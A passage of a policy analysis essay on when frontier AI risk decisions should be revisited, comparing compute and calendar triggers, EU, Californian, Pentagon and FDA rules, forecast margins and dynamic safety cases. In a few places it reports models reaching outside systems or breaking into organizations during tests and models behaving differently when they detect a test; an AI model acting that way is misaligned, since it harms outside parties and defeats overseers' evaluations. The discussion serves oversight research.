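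One clear strength of OpenAI's rule is that it covers changes in deployment conditions, which counting computation would miss. For example, its list includes turning on fine-tuning for customers, a decision that involves no training. But the clause on incremental updates is nearly circular, because OpenAI must test an update only if it brings an unexpected increase in capability, and it has to test the update to find that out. Staff probably run some quick automated tests on every update, but the clause does not require them to.

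### Legal tests for a modified model

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, roughly the company that develops it and puts it on the market. Many other firms fine-tune that model for their own products. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission proposed that such a firm becomes a provider itself when its modification uses more than one third of the computation used to train the original model.

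A firm that does not know and cannot estimate the original figure uses a fixed substitute. For a model the EU classes as posing systemic risk, the substitute is one third of 10²⁵ operations, because the Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵. For other general-purpose models, it is one third of 10²³.

The test decides who is responsible, not whether an old risk decision still holds, but it can lead to a new decision. A firm that exceeds the threshold when modifying a systemic-risk model has to assess and reduce the risks of its own version, so a new party decides whether to accept the risks of the changed system. For a less powerful model, the firm's duties cover only its modification, and it mainly has to document what it did. The guidelines are not binding law, and the Commission called the one-third figure indicative.

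California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also known as SB 53, requires a developer to publish a report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. The law does not define "substantially modified" or set a ratio for it. Instead, it requires large developers to explain in their safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial enough. A developer could set a fixed number or promise to use its judgment.

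### Retesting in US defense policy

The Pentagon's rules for autonomous weapons come closer to requiring reassessment after any change. Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires a program that changes a weapon after its initial operational tests to verify and test it again, to make sure that critical safety features still work. Engineers use regression tests, repeating earlier tests on the new version to see whether anything has broken. If the change lets the weapon operate in new ways, those may need their own tests. The directive sets no minimum size of change, and it also covers changes that a weapon undergoes through machine learning.

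The rules for certain autonomous weapons include something like re-acceptance. Senior officials must approve these weapons before development and again before fielding. An approved weapon can need a fresh review if its algorithms, missions or operating environment differ substantially from those they approved.

Department of Defense Manual 5000.101, which governs operational testing (testing under realistic conditions), requires program managers to include in their post-fielding plan the criteria that will trigger new tests and reports. The test strategy must also include a plan for monitoring changes to the "design or environment" that may require further testing, and list the measures of performance that testers must re-evaluate as sensors, data and threats change. Testers' plans must record when, how and how often each model is trained, and which regression tests follow.

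So the manual requires each program to commit to triggers in advance, but lets the program choose them. Neither the manual nor the directive sets a compute factor or a number of months, so military practice offers limited support for numerical triggers. Under both military practice and numerical triggers, though, the change itself is enough to require an examination, without evidence of danger.

The manual also does not cover generative AI or reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. The department plans to add them when test procedures mature. The manual would therefore not cover a language model even if the military built it into a weapon.

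### What a fine-tuning run adds to 10²⁵ operations

Suppose a developer has trained a model with 10²⁵ operations, and a customer fine-tunes it. A common rule of thumb puts the cost of training at about six operations for each parameter and each token, where a token is a word or part of a word. Two of the six come from running the model forward over the text and four from working backward to adjust the weights. With N parameters and D tokens:

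operations ≈ 6 × N × D

If the model has 100 billion parameters (10¹¹), the original run processed 10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 10¹¹) tokens, or about 17 trillion. The customer trains on 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, going through them three times, for a total of 30 million tokens. The fine-tuning run takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10⁷ = 1.8 × 10¹⁹ operations, about two millionths of the original training compute. These sizes are illustrative, and real runs vary widely.

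Under the Commission's test, the customer becomes a provider after using more than 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. This run would have to be about 185,000 times larger to reach that threshold. A much larger project, with 10 billion tokens of specialist text, would use 6 × 10²¹ operations, still less than 1/500 of the threshold.

The developers' own factors take more added compute to reach. If algorithms stay the same, a fourfold increase means adding 3 × 10²⁵ operations to the original 10²⁵, and a sixfold increase means adding 5 × 10²⁵. California's law would not cover the model until the developer had added more than 9 × 10²⁵ operations, because the law applies only above 10²⁶.

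Compute triggers can catch some changes after the main training run. If a developer spent another 10²⁵ operations on reinforcement learning, the total would double, which would just reach the factor in OpenAI's old rule. An outside firm that did the same would be well past the Commission's threshold of a third. But a customer teaching a model the vocabulary of tax law, or someone training a downloaded copy to stop refusing requests, uses so little computation that no plausible threshold would catch them. Even if the Commission cut its threshold to a thousandth, the customer would still be more than 500 times below it.

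### A scaffold that uses no training

A new scaffold adds no training computation, so it cannot trigger a rule that counts only training computation, however low the threshold. Anthropic's performance-based definition didn't cover scaffolds either, because it concerned pretrained models, and Anthropic put scaffolds under the six-month condition.

The table applies each rule to the same 10²⁵ model, assuming its developer assessed it in January and the fine-tuning run and the scaffold both appear in March.

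| Rule | What triggers it | Fine-tuning run of 1.8 × 10¹⁹ operations | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2025), compute | Effective compute of 4 × 10²⁵ | No | No |
| Anthropic (2025), time | Six months | Not until July | Not until July |
| Google DeepMind (2024), compute | Effective compute of 6 × 10²⁵ | No | No |
| Google DeepMind (2024), time | Three months | Not until April | Not until April |
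| European Commission | More than 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations spent on the modification | No | No |
| California | "Substantially modified", for models above 10²⁶ operations | No, the model is too small | No, the model is too small |
| OpenAI (2025) | Judgment | Ordinarily not, if the model was below High | Possibly, if OpenAI adds it as a major feature |

The DeepMind and Anthropic rows make the rules look slightly better than they are, since both companies wrote them for their own models and neither promised to inspect each customer's version. OpenAI's row depends on who builds the scaffold. If OpenAI does, a reviewer could call it a significant new feature. If an outside programmer does, OpenAI has not made a new or updated deployment, and the scaffold would fall under the company's separate promise to watch for better elicitation techniques.

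Reassessing after a set number of months works better here than reassessing after a set increase in compute, although elapsed time doesn't measure anything about the model. In the previous section's invented example, the developer's model kept the same weights for a year while its risk rose from Medium to High, so no compute trigger would have applied. Under a six-month rule starting in January, testers would have returned in July, after the March scaffold and the June increase in the number of attempts, and could have measured both. They would probably have missed the new way of wording requests that a researcher published in August, and the next test would not have come until January. Under a three-month rule, they would have tested in April, July and October and caught all three changes, provided they used the scaffolds and prompts then in public circulation.

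### Is a crude trigger better than discretion?

The obvious objection is that neither compute nor months measure danger. The arithmetic shows that computation is a weak guide after release, and it may be getting worse before release too. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities "without as much training as the previous paradigm". If so, the same multiple of computation now corresponds to a bigger change in ability than it did when the companies chose their numbers. Anthropic's version partly avoids this problem because it works back from test results. But the quality of its trigger then depends on tests that only the company can run, so this more accurate measure is harder for outsiders to check.

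Defenders can accept all of this and still argue that the realistic alternative is discretion, which has a poor record. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about significant actions, including pausing development, and the researchers concluded that such wording limits what outsiders can verify. However, the study graded documents and did not test whether companies with fixed triggers make better decisions.

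Numbers also make backsliding easier to see. Zhu traced 306 material changes to existing commitments across revisions of the frameworks and found that 75% weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. Language models did most of the coding, and no second person checked it independently, so the exact share is uncertain. Revisions repeatedly removed figures from commitments about triggers and thresholds. DeepMind, for instance, had defined one threshold as AI research "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" from the 2020–2024 rate. A later version dropped the "2x", while the announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened". Anyone comparing the two versions can see that the number is gone, but it would be much harder to show that a change from "significant" to "substantial" had weakened a commitment.

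As Stelling and colleagues point out, a large developer in California can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but what counts as a violation is unclear. A developer could more easily defend its judgment that an update was insignificant than its failure to run a test it had promised every six months. Numerical commitments may therefore be more useful to regulators, but the legal risk also gives companies a reason not to make them.

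The case for a crude trigger is persuasive for calendar rules and much less so for compute rules. A crude trigger beats discretion if its errors are mostly false alarms, because a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary round of tests. Calendar rules err this way, at least when the interval is short. Compute rules mostly err by missing changes that need testing, and they never apply to most changes after release. A compute threshold can be worse than none if staff assume that a change below it is cleared. Anthropic's 2025 policy came close to this, since it held that "no further testing is necessary" below the "notably more capable" standard.

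That policy partly avoided the objection because the Responsible Scaling Officer could order a comprehensive assessment at any time. The officer could use judgment to add tests, but not to cancel those the fixed triggers required. This is the best version of the fixed-trigger view, and it fits the military pattern reasonably well, since a program can always examine more than its contract demands. Someone still has to notice the scaffold in March for the test to happen before July.

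### Which rules are still in force

Companies can also change the numbers that are meant to bind them in advance. Anthropic dropped its fourfold and six-month triggers on February 24, 2026, when it released the third version of what it called a "voluntary framework" and moved to periodic risk reports (Anthropic, 2026). Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the newest version found, took effect on July 8 and keeps the reports. DeepMind dropped its sixfold and three-month figures in its first revision, in February 2025, and instead said it intended to test its most powerful models regularly.

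OpenAI's judgment-based rule remains in force. In a separate document on its legal duties, published in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. By August, the company was preparing another version after an unreleased model had reached outside systems during internal cyber tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

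The public rules have lasted better. The Pentagon's manual took effect in December 2024, and California's law on January 1, 2026. The EU's duties for general-purpose models and the Commission's one-third test have applied since August 2025. Of all these rules, only the one-third test still puts a number on the size of a modification, and an ordinary fine-tuning run is several orders of magnitude too small to meet it.

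## The case for accepting future improvements at release

Under a six-month trigger, people can use a new scaffold for months before anyone tests the model with it. A developer could close that gap by having the person who signs off on the release accept the risk of what the model could become over a stated period, such as a year, as people apply better tools, prompts and further training to it. If the model then improved no more than forecast, nobody would have to sign again.

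This view is a reconstruction from developers' frameworks, a study that graded them, and the American rules for medical devices.

A signer who expects a model to improve within months, but accepts only its risk at release, accepts an estimate that he already believes will soon be too low. Refusing is also least disruptive before release, when the developer can delay the model or add safeguards without taking anything away from customers. A year later, businesses may have built products on the model.

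### What the signer needs to know

The decision depends on measuring the model's current abilities well. Testers have to get as much out of the model as a capable attacker could, or some of the apparent improvement after release will be ability it already had. When Stelling and colleagues scored twelve developers' frameworks, they looked for evidence that a developer's tests put an upper bound on what attackers could achieve with the resources and methods available to them. For example, testers might use a version of the model fine-tuned for the dangerous task, or one without the training that makes it refuse requests, and report how much computation they spent on the fine-tuning.

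Then somebody has to forecast how far the score will rise. The natural evidence is how quickly people improved earlier models after release. The forecast should be higher for models that reason at length before answering, because users can often get better results from them just by paying for more computation.

The forecast determines the safety margin, which is the gap the developer leaves between the model's current score and the capability threshold. Stelling and colleagues want margins because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly, and they want developers to use forecasts to justify the size of the margin.

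The signer also has to state when the acceptance lapses. A sensible list of conditions would be:

- the stated period ends
- a test or a published result puts the model above the range forecast for that date
- the developer does something the forecast left out, such as publishing the weights or opening the model to a new group of users
- a safeguard that the signer relied on stops working

Without conditions like these, the signer would be giving permanent permission on the basis of one forecast.

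### A worked margin

Take a test on which the capability threshold is a score of 50 percent, and suppose that the developer expects gains of 10 to 25 points within a year. The model must still be below 50 at the end of the year, so:

highest acceptable score today = 50 − forecast gain

| Forecast gain in a year | Score today must be below | Would a model that scores 30 qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points (low end) | 40 | Yes |
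| 17.5 points (middle) | 32.5 | Yes |
| 25 points (high end) | 25 | No |
| 40 points (forecast was too low) | 10 | No |

A cautious signer uses the high end of the forecast and accepts only scores below 25. The same model, with a score of 30, therefore passes or fails depending on which end the signer chooses.

The signer could instead accept a small chance that the model will cross the threshold. If every gain between 10 and 25 points is equally likely, a model that scores 30 has a one-in-three chance of reaching 50 within the year, and one that scores 27 has about a one-in-eight chance. Someone then has to decide what chance is tolerable. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve developers had expressed its risk tolerance as a product of severity and probability, so a signer at those companies would have no published figure to use.

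A shorter acceptance period allows a higher score. If gains build up evenly over the year, a six-month acceptance has to cover at most 12.5 points, so the limit rises to 37.5. For three months, the limit is 43.75. Frequent tests can therefore partly replace a wide margin.

Forecasting gains in percentage points can also mislead. Suppose a new technique triples a model's odds of success. A model that scores 10 percent succeeds once for every nine failures. Tripling those odds gives three successes for every nine failures, or 25 percent, a gain of 15 points. A developer that had seen only this case might forecast a 15-point gain from any starting score and, to stay below 50 percent, accept any score below 35. But the same technique would take a model from 35 percent to about 62 percent. With tripled odds, the highest safe score is just under 25 percent.

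The computing budget also matters, because three independent attempts turn a 25 percent success rate into about 58 percent. A user who can recognize a correct answer would therefore pass the threshold on the day of release without any new technique. The threshold and the score have to refer to the same number of attempts, and the forecast has to include any larger budget that users could afford later in the year.

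In this example, the cautious limit is half the threshold. A developer can still release a model that scores above the limit by treating it as though it had already crossed the threshold and applying the stronger safeguards at release. The main drawback is that the developer takes on safeguards the model may not need yet.

### How developers allow for later gains

Developers have adopted parts of this approach, mostly without numbers. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, testers had to consider what a realistic attacker could gain from scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting. Staff were also right to forecast whether further training and elicitation would raise the test results before the next full round of tests, but these forecasts were informal and the policy attached no number to them.

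Meta has published the weights of many of its models, so it has more reason than most developers to consider what other people will add to them. Under its framework, testers equip a model with the tools and scaffolding that a particular attacker could find in the current ecosystem. They also consider abilities, such as automating AI research, that might speed up later improvements. Because the testers use current tools, their tests would not cover a scaffold published a month after release. Meta does consider future costs, acknowledging that "financial constraints may become less of a barrier to misuse".

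To score well on one of the criteria used by Stelling and colleagues, a developer had to document how it factors later improvements into its measurements, or state the size of its margin and justify it with forecasts, or both. The table shows the scores for this criterion and two related ones.

| Developer | Tests match attackers' efforts | Allows for post-training gains | Sets how often to test |
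|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 75% | 50% | 100% |
| Microsoft | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| OpenAI | 90% | 25% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| Meta | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| G42 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Amazon | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| NVIDIA | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Naver | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Magic | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cohere | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Developers describe how they measure a model's current capabilities much better than how they allow for future gains. OpenAI has the highest score in the first column but only 25% in the second. It also scores zero for setting a frequency of tests, so an outsider can't learn from its framework what margin it leaves for future gains or when it will test again. Naver tests frequently but makes no allowance for gains between tests.

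Even the two scores of 50% only weakly support this approach. Stelling and colleagues credited Anthropic with taking account of "widely accessible" improvements when it judges a model's capabilities. They credited Microsoft with promising to re-evaluate its models at least every six months, which involves no margin. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, mentioned a quantitative safety buffer, and the researchers say Anthropic would have scored higher if it had kept that version's fuller procedures. A developer may also use margins that it has never published.

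### The precedent in medical devices

American regulators already approve some changes in advance. A company that sells a medical device in the United States must generally make a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when it changes the device's intended use or makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For a company that regularly retrains its software, this could mean repeated submissions. A law passed in December 2022 lets the company skip these submissions for changes that follow a "predetermined change control plan" the FDA has already authorized.

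According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which covers devices that use AI, a plan should contain:

- a description of the specific modifications that the company intends to make, including how the modified device should perform
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing each modification, with acceptance criteria fixed in advance
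- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the modifications, and of how the company will reduce the risks

The plan can cover updates that people make and updates that the software makes to itself, but it cannot authorize improvements in general. According to the FDA Law Blog (2025), the agency recommends that a plan include only a "limited number" of modifications and describe each one specifically. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and its decision must cover every modification in the plan.

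Suppose a company sells software that looks for fractures in X-rays. Its plan lists retraining on images from a new brand of scanner and sets a minimum detection rate. If the retrained version reaches that rate under the protocol, the company can release it without asking the FDA again. The company will probably need a new submission to release a version that falls short. It will also need one to make the software look for tumors, because that changes the intended use. Changing the plan requires authorization too. A company that departs from its plan generally breaks the law, and the FDA can seize the device or seek an injunction.

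Other safeguards limit the advance permission. The FDA recommends that labels tell users that the device has such a plan and that updates may change how it performs. For devices that need full premarket approval, the agency must refuse a plan if the company's manufacturing does not meet quality rules. When a competitor seeks clearance by showing that its product is equivalent to an existing one, it must compare its product with the version that existed before any changes under the plan, so that a series of approved changes does not become the baseline for the next product.

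The guidance is a set of recommendations. The FDA (2025) reissued it under the same title in August 2025 and kept the three parts of the plan. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) reports that the new edition still explains when a modification triggers a new submission.

The FDA precedent fits a developer's own updates well. An AI company could list the updates it plans for the year, set the highest score that each may reach on tests of dangerous abilities, and release only the versions that do not exceed it. The precedent fits poorly when other people make the changes. Under an FDA plan, the company tests each modification before it reaches patients. Nobody tests an outsider's scaffold before use, so a safety margin has to rest on the forecast alone. The FDA is also independent of the company that wants to sell the device, whereas AI developers mostly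 approve their own forecasts.

### Current risk and projected risk in MIL-STD-882

The military standard's target risk is also a projection, but it only covers expected improvements in safety, and officials don't accept a risk at its target level until the planned mitigations are in place.

An acceptance that covers future capability gains would count expected increases in risk before they happen. This is cautious in the same way as the standard, which does not count expected reductions in risk until they happen. It would also change who signs. In the invented example of the model that repairs software, the risk was Medium in January and High by August. If the analysts had forecast that rise, the January decision would have gone to the counterpart of the most senior official, with the users' formal concurrence, instead of to the program manager's counterpart.

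It is unclear whether the standard would then excuse the developer from a new signature in August. Under paragraph 4.3.8, the developer could argue that the risk level had not risen, because it had already assessed the hazard as High. Gill's reading suggests that a new signature would be needed, because she ties each acceptance to a given configuration, and a forecast describes a range of configurations that do not exist yet. Paragraph 4.3.7 also refers to "known" hazards, and a skill that nobody has yet drawn out of the model is hard to call known.

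A program could account for some future improvements by testing the model with the best scaffold available and the largest computing budget it expects anyone to use. The official would then be asked to accept the risk of a combination that engineers had tested. This accounts for scaffolds that already exist and for larger budgets, but not for prompts discovered after release.

### Published weights allow only one acceptance

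If a developer runs a model on its own servers and the signer later refuses to accept a higher risk, the developer can limit the model's tools, restrict its users or withdraw it. If the developer has published the weights, it can take down its own file, but the copies people have already downloaded will keep working. A second signature would only record the new risk, and a refusal would not protect anyone from those copies. The decision to publish is therefore the last one that can control this risk, so it has to cover what people will do with the model later.

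Before a developer publishes a model's weights, testers have to measure the model without its safeguards and should try fine-tuning it for harmful tasks themselves, as OpenAI did before it published model weights in 2025. Writing "one year" on the form also does not limit the period of risk to a year. If the gains in the example continue at the same pace, they will total 20 to 50 points over two years. The model would have to score below 30 today to allow for a 20-point gain, and no score would be low enough to allow for a 50-point gain.

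Supporters of open release can reply that the danger from an old model stops growing once equally capable models are freely available elsewhere, because attackers then gain little from this one. The forecast therefore needs to run only until then. This is a reasonable way to limit the period, but it makes the period depend on what other companies release. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could allow standards to weaken collectively. That could happen here too, because each developer that expects the others to publish soon can justify a short period and a thin margin.

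Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can replace part of its forecast with a measurement. It can offer the model on its own servers for some months, watch how much people improve it, and publish the weights only if enough of the margin is left. The measurement will probably be low, because customers on a company's servers usually have less freedom to retrain the model than people who hold the weights.

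### When the forecast is wrong

Forecasts of this kind are likely to fail when the gains are largest. A forecast based on past improvements handles gradual ones quite well, such as somewhat better prompts and scaffolds, but a new kind of technique has no track record to extrapolate from and may produce the biggest jump. If the developer forecasts a 25-point gain and accepts a model that scores 24 on that basis, but the real gain is 40, the model ends the year at 64 instead of the expected 49.

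The forecaster's incentives make this worse. A model that scores 28 fails the cautious test, but it passes if someone lowers the high end of the forecast from 25 points to 21. Nobody can show the lower figure is wrong until the year is over. Outsiders rarely get to check, either. In the study by Stelling and colleagues, no developer scored above 25% for having third parties vet its evaluation methods.

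A signer who leaves no margin for later improvement is also forecasting that the model will not improve at all. That forecast is almost certainly too low, so it understates the risk. Ordinary progress over a year can exceed a margin of zero, but it would take an exceptional year to exceed a margin of 25 points. Forecasters need only estimate roughly how large the total gain could be, without knowing which technique will produce it, and widen the range if past estimates have proved too low. Developers could make those estimates easier to judge by publishing them at release.

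The lapse conditions are meant to catch gains that exceed the forecast. Suppose again that the accepted model scores 24 and that gains are running at 40 points a year. After six months, the model scores 44 on a test, above the forecast's maximum of 36.5. The acceptance lapses while the model is still six points below the threshold, so the developer has some time to respond. But if the entire gain comes from one technique in the second month, the model jumps to 64, past the threshold, and the developer doesn't find out until the midyear test, four months later.

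This reply is fairly convincing for a model on the developer's own servers, provided that somebody keeps testing it. The margin covers ordinary progress between tests, and the tests limit the damage from a bad forecast. The need for testing undercuts part of the view's appeal, however, because a developer that stops testing after release has no way to learn that its acceptance has lapsed. The reply mostly fails for published weights, because the developer could not recall the copies even if a midyear test showed that the forecast was wrong. Models with published weights therefore depend most on a good forecast, and a developer that cannot defend the high end of its forecast range has a strong reason not to publish the weights.

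## The case for reassessing on a schedule and on new evidence

A developer can make every acceptance of risk temporary instead of forecasting how far a model will improve. An official accepts a model's risk until a fixed date, or until evidence shows that the risk is higher than he thought, and then somebody has to decide again.

The main argument for reassessing on a schedule is that no list of triggers catches every change. Compute thresholds miss scaffolds, change control misses alterations that strangers make to downloaded copies, and forecasts can miss techniques not yet invented. Testing on fixed dates doesn't require such a list, because testers measure whatever has changed since their last visit. Stelling and colleagues scored most of the twelve developers near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks, so an unexpected risk may go undetected until a routine test.

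MIL-STD-882's paragraphs on re-acceptance cover new data and changes, but they set no date on which an acceptance expires. The case for scheduled reassessment comes from a company policy, a European code and research on safety cases, none of which was written to apply the military standard.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it replaced tests triggered by a model's growth with periodic Risk Reports. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must publish one every three to six months. Each report covers every publicly available model and any internal model that could pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. Staff record test results, list the safeguards in place, and estimate the remaining risk. They must also explain why the benefits justify that risk and account for any safeguard that lapsed or changed since the previous report.

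Since July 2026, each report has described Anthropic's models as of a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication. The company wanted its reports to be thorough without having to absorb last-minute changes. Anthropic published the first report in February 2026 and the second on August 14, with a coverage date of July 15. The gap between the two reports was near the longest the policy allows.

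Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis if it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analyzed in public. It must also publish one within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than the models it has already analyzed in public.

Both events concern a new, stronger model, so neither covers new evidence about an old one. If a researcher found in September that a model released in May could do something the August report had ruled out, the policy would not require Anthropic to publish anything until the next report. Staff could still act on the finding, and the policy lets the company pause whenever it sees fit, but the written rule has only a schedule and a narrow trigger for new evidence.

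Anthropic has also found that frequent testing has a drawback. Its first policy set a three-month interval, and in October 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late. It then doubled the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one had pushed teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones. That reason is plausible, since a hurried test can miss abilities that a careful one would find, but the company also gave itself more time after missing its own deadline.

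### The European code and Microsoft's six months

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) has a much broader evidence trigger for reassessment. Developers can sign the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Before a signatory puts a model with systemic risk on the market, it must write a Model Report that explains why the risks are acceptable and lists the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold.

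The signatory must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the explanation has been "materially undermined". The code's examples include:

- one of the listed conditions has come true
- the model's abilities have changed materially, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing power per answer
- people use the model in materially different ways, or have built it into different systems
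- a serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one
- better test methods, or other developments, suggest that the assessment was wrong

These examples cover nearly every way a released model's effective capability can shift, including the discovery that an unchanged model could already do more than was known. They also resemble the sources of new data at the end of paragraph 4.3.7. A developer that changes the model on purpose must finish the update before releasing the new version. For other grounds, the code allows a "reasonable" time after the developer becomes aware of them.

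For its most capable models on the market, a signatory must also send the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months. It can skip the update if it will release a more capable model within a month, if the model qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed, or if the model's capabilities, tendencies and means of acting have not changed since the last report.

That last exception weakens the schedule where it is most useful. The developer's model file may be unchanged since its January release, while outsiders have published two new scaffolds for it. The scaffolds give the model new means of acting, but a careless company could decide that nothing had changed, skip the update, and never run the test that would have shown otherwise.

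In the first version of its framework, which it replaced in 2026, Microsoft promised to re-evaluate models every six months. Zhu found 21 material changes between the two versions, only three of which Microsoft clearly identified in its own list of changes. A customer therefore can't safely assume that the six-month promise survived, and has to compare the two documents line by line to find out.

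### Safety cases that stay linked to measurements

Whether a reassessment is scheduled or prompted by new evidence, somebody has to work out which earlier conclusions depended on test results that have since been replaced. This is hard in practice because a Risk Report can run to well over a hundred pages, and few people will reread it all for each new result.

A safety case can help organize reassessment. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Narrower claims support a broad claim, and evidence such as a test score supports each narrower claim. Engineers in other industries usually write the argument before a system enters service and seldom revise it. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan et al., 2024) proposes software to help developers keep the argument up to date after release.

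The proposal combines two ideas from self-driving cars. Safety performance indicators, which the industry standard UL 4600 recommends, are measurements attached to particular claims, each with a limit it should not cross. Checkable safety arguments let a computer test whether their claims still agree with the current state of the system. When a measurement crosses its limit, the software flags the attached claim and the broader claims that depend on it. Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated the method on a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous hacking abilities.

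Suppose a developer's top claim is that its model gives criminals little help in attacking hospitals. Two narrower claims support it. Claim A is that the model usually cannot break into a realistic computer network without a skilled person's help. Claim B is that a classifier blocks most requests to attack networks.

The developer tests Claim A on 50 practice networks and sets a limit of 10 percent on the share the model can break into. It also records the test conditions, including the scaffold and the number of attempts. In January the model breaks into two networks, or 4 percent, so Claim A holds and a manager accepts the risk.

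In August a researcher publishes a better way of wording requests. Testers repeat the test with the new wording, and the model breaks into nine networks, or 18 percent. The software marks Claim A as unsupported and reopens the top claim, which depended on Claim A. The evidence for Claim B is unaffected, so that claim stands and staff don't have to repeat the work on the classifier.

The developer now has to make the classifier stricter and argue that Claim B is enough alone, restrict who may use the model, or withdraw the model. The first option would require better evidence for Claim B than it needed before. Whichever the developer chooses, the argument has changed since the manager signed in January, so he needs to sign again or send the decision to somebody more senior.

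Fifty networks is a small sample. A model with a true success rate of 15 percent, above the 10 percent limit, would still score within the limit about one time in five. A model with a true rate of 8 percent would score above the limit about as often. A larger test would reduce both errors, but it would cost more and so be harder to run often.

The software also reacts only to measurements that somebody takes. In the example, nothing would reopen Claim A if the testers never heard about the new wording. Cârlan and colleagues' proposal doesn't cover whether the original argument was correct, so if Claim A rested on a poor test from the start, the software would keep updating a flawed argument.

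Test results are doubtful for some models. Infobae's *Anthropic advirtió a los inversores que su IA es un riesgo* (2026), an article on Anthropic's October filing for a stock-market listing, reports that the company admitted its models behave differently when they detect a test. A model could therefore score the same in every round of testing while its behavior in real use changed.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August shows that current practice has come partway toward this format. Its chapter on misaligned models (models that pursue goals their developers did not intend) rests on eight numbered claims. Claim 1 is that models "are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". A developer could tie that claim to tests of whether a model can carry out a hidden task without getting caught. But a sub-claim of Claim 3 is that experience with earlier Anthropic models makes a certain kind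 of hidden misalignment unlikely. No single score could confirm or refute that, so a person would have to decide when new experience had undermined it. Dynamic safety cases therefore seem more practical for hacking or biology, where a claim can rest on a test score, than for arguments about a model's motives.

### What can happen between two reports

A schedule limits how long an outdated estimate can last, but the limit is looser than it looks. Under Anthropic's rules, a change on the day after a coverage date misses that report. It then has to wait for the next one, which may appear six months after the first. If both reports describe the models as they stood a month before publication, these are the waits between a change and the first report that must reflect it:

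| Gap between reports | Shortest wait | Average wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 1 month | 2.5 months | 4 months |
| Six months | 1 month | 4 months | 7 months |

The averages assume that changes are equally likely at any time and that none of them triggers a separate analysis. A change on July 16, 2026, might not appear in a Risk Report until mid-February 2027.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 between the coverage date and the publication of the August report, so the report did not have to cover the company's newest public model. In the same window, on July 23, Anthropic began reviewing test transcripts and found that its models had broken into outside organizations, with the earliest break-in having gone unnoticed for about three months, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress. Anthropic finished training two more unreleased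 models between August and October, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, an Indian Express article on a study by METR, an independent organization that tests AI models.

In that study, METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an uncertainty range of 1.5 to 2.8. If that is about right, a six-month gap between reports now covers roughly as much progress as eleven months did before. This estimate concerns successive models more than changes to a released one, but a calendar interval gives less protection as progress speeds up unless the developer shortens it.

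The clearest test so far came in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic has a capability threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which it counts as met if it observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double their normal rate and automation is a plausible cause. On November 5, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

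Five days later, Anthropic told the US securities regulator that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", according to the filing as quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). The day before the filing, Anthropic had written that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, probably did not meet the threshold. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since one is about a model and the other is about the company's research as a whole.

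This finding came between two Risk Reports and became public through a stock-market filing. The policy's rule on separate analyses doesn't clearly apply to it either, because the rule concerns particular models and the finding was about future ones. Anthropic had also warned investors, Infobae reported, that it might not recognize a significant acceleration until after it happened, because the company measures its pace with data that arrive late.

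### Whether a report amounts to an acceptance

A developer could publish a careful report every three months without any named person accepting the risk it describes.

Anthropic's policy does name the people who must review and approve each Risk Report, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. They also make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans to develop or release models. Since the report must explain why the benefits justify the risks, their approval is fairly close to a signature under MIL-STD-882.

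The military rule, however, generally sends decisions about higher risks to more senior officials, while at Anthropic the same two people approve every report. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar dangers. The military rule also requires formal concurrence from representatives of the people exposed to a Serious or High risk, and Anthropic's policy has no equivalent.

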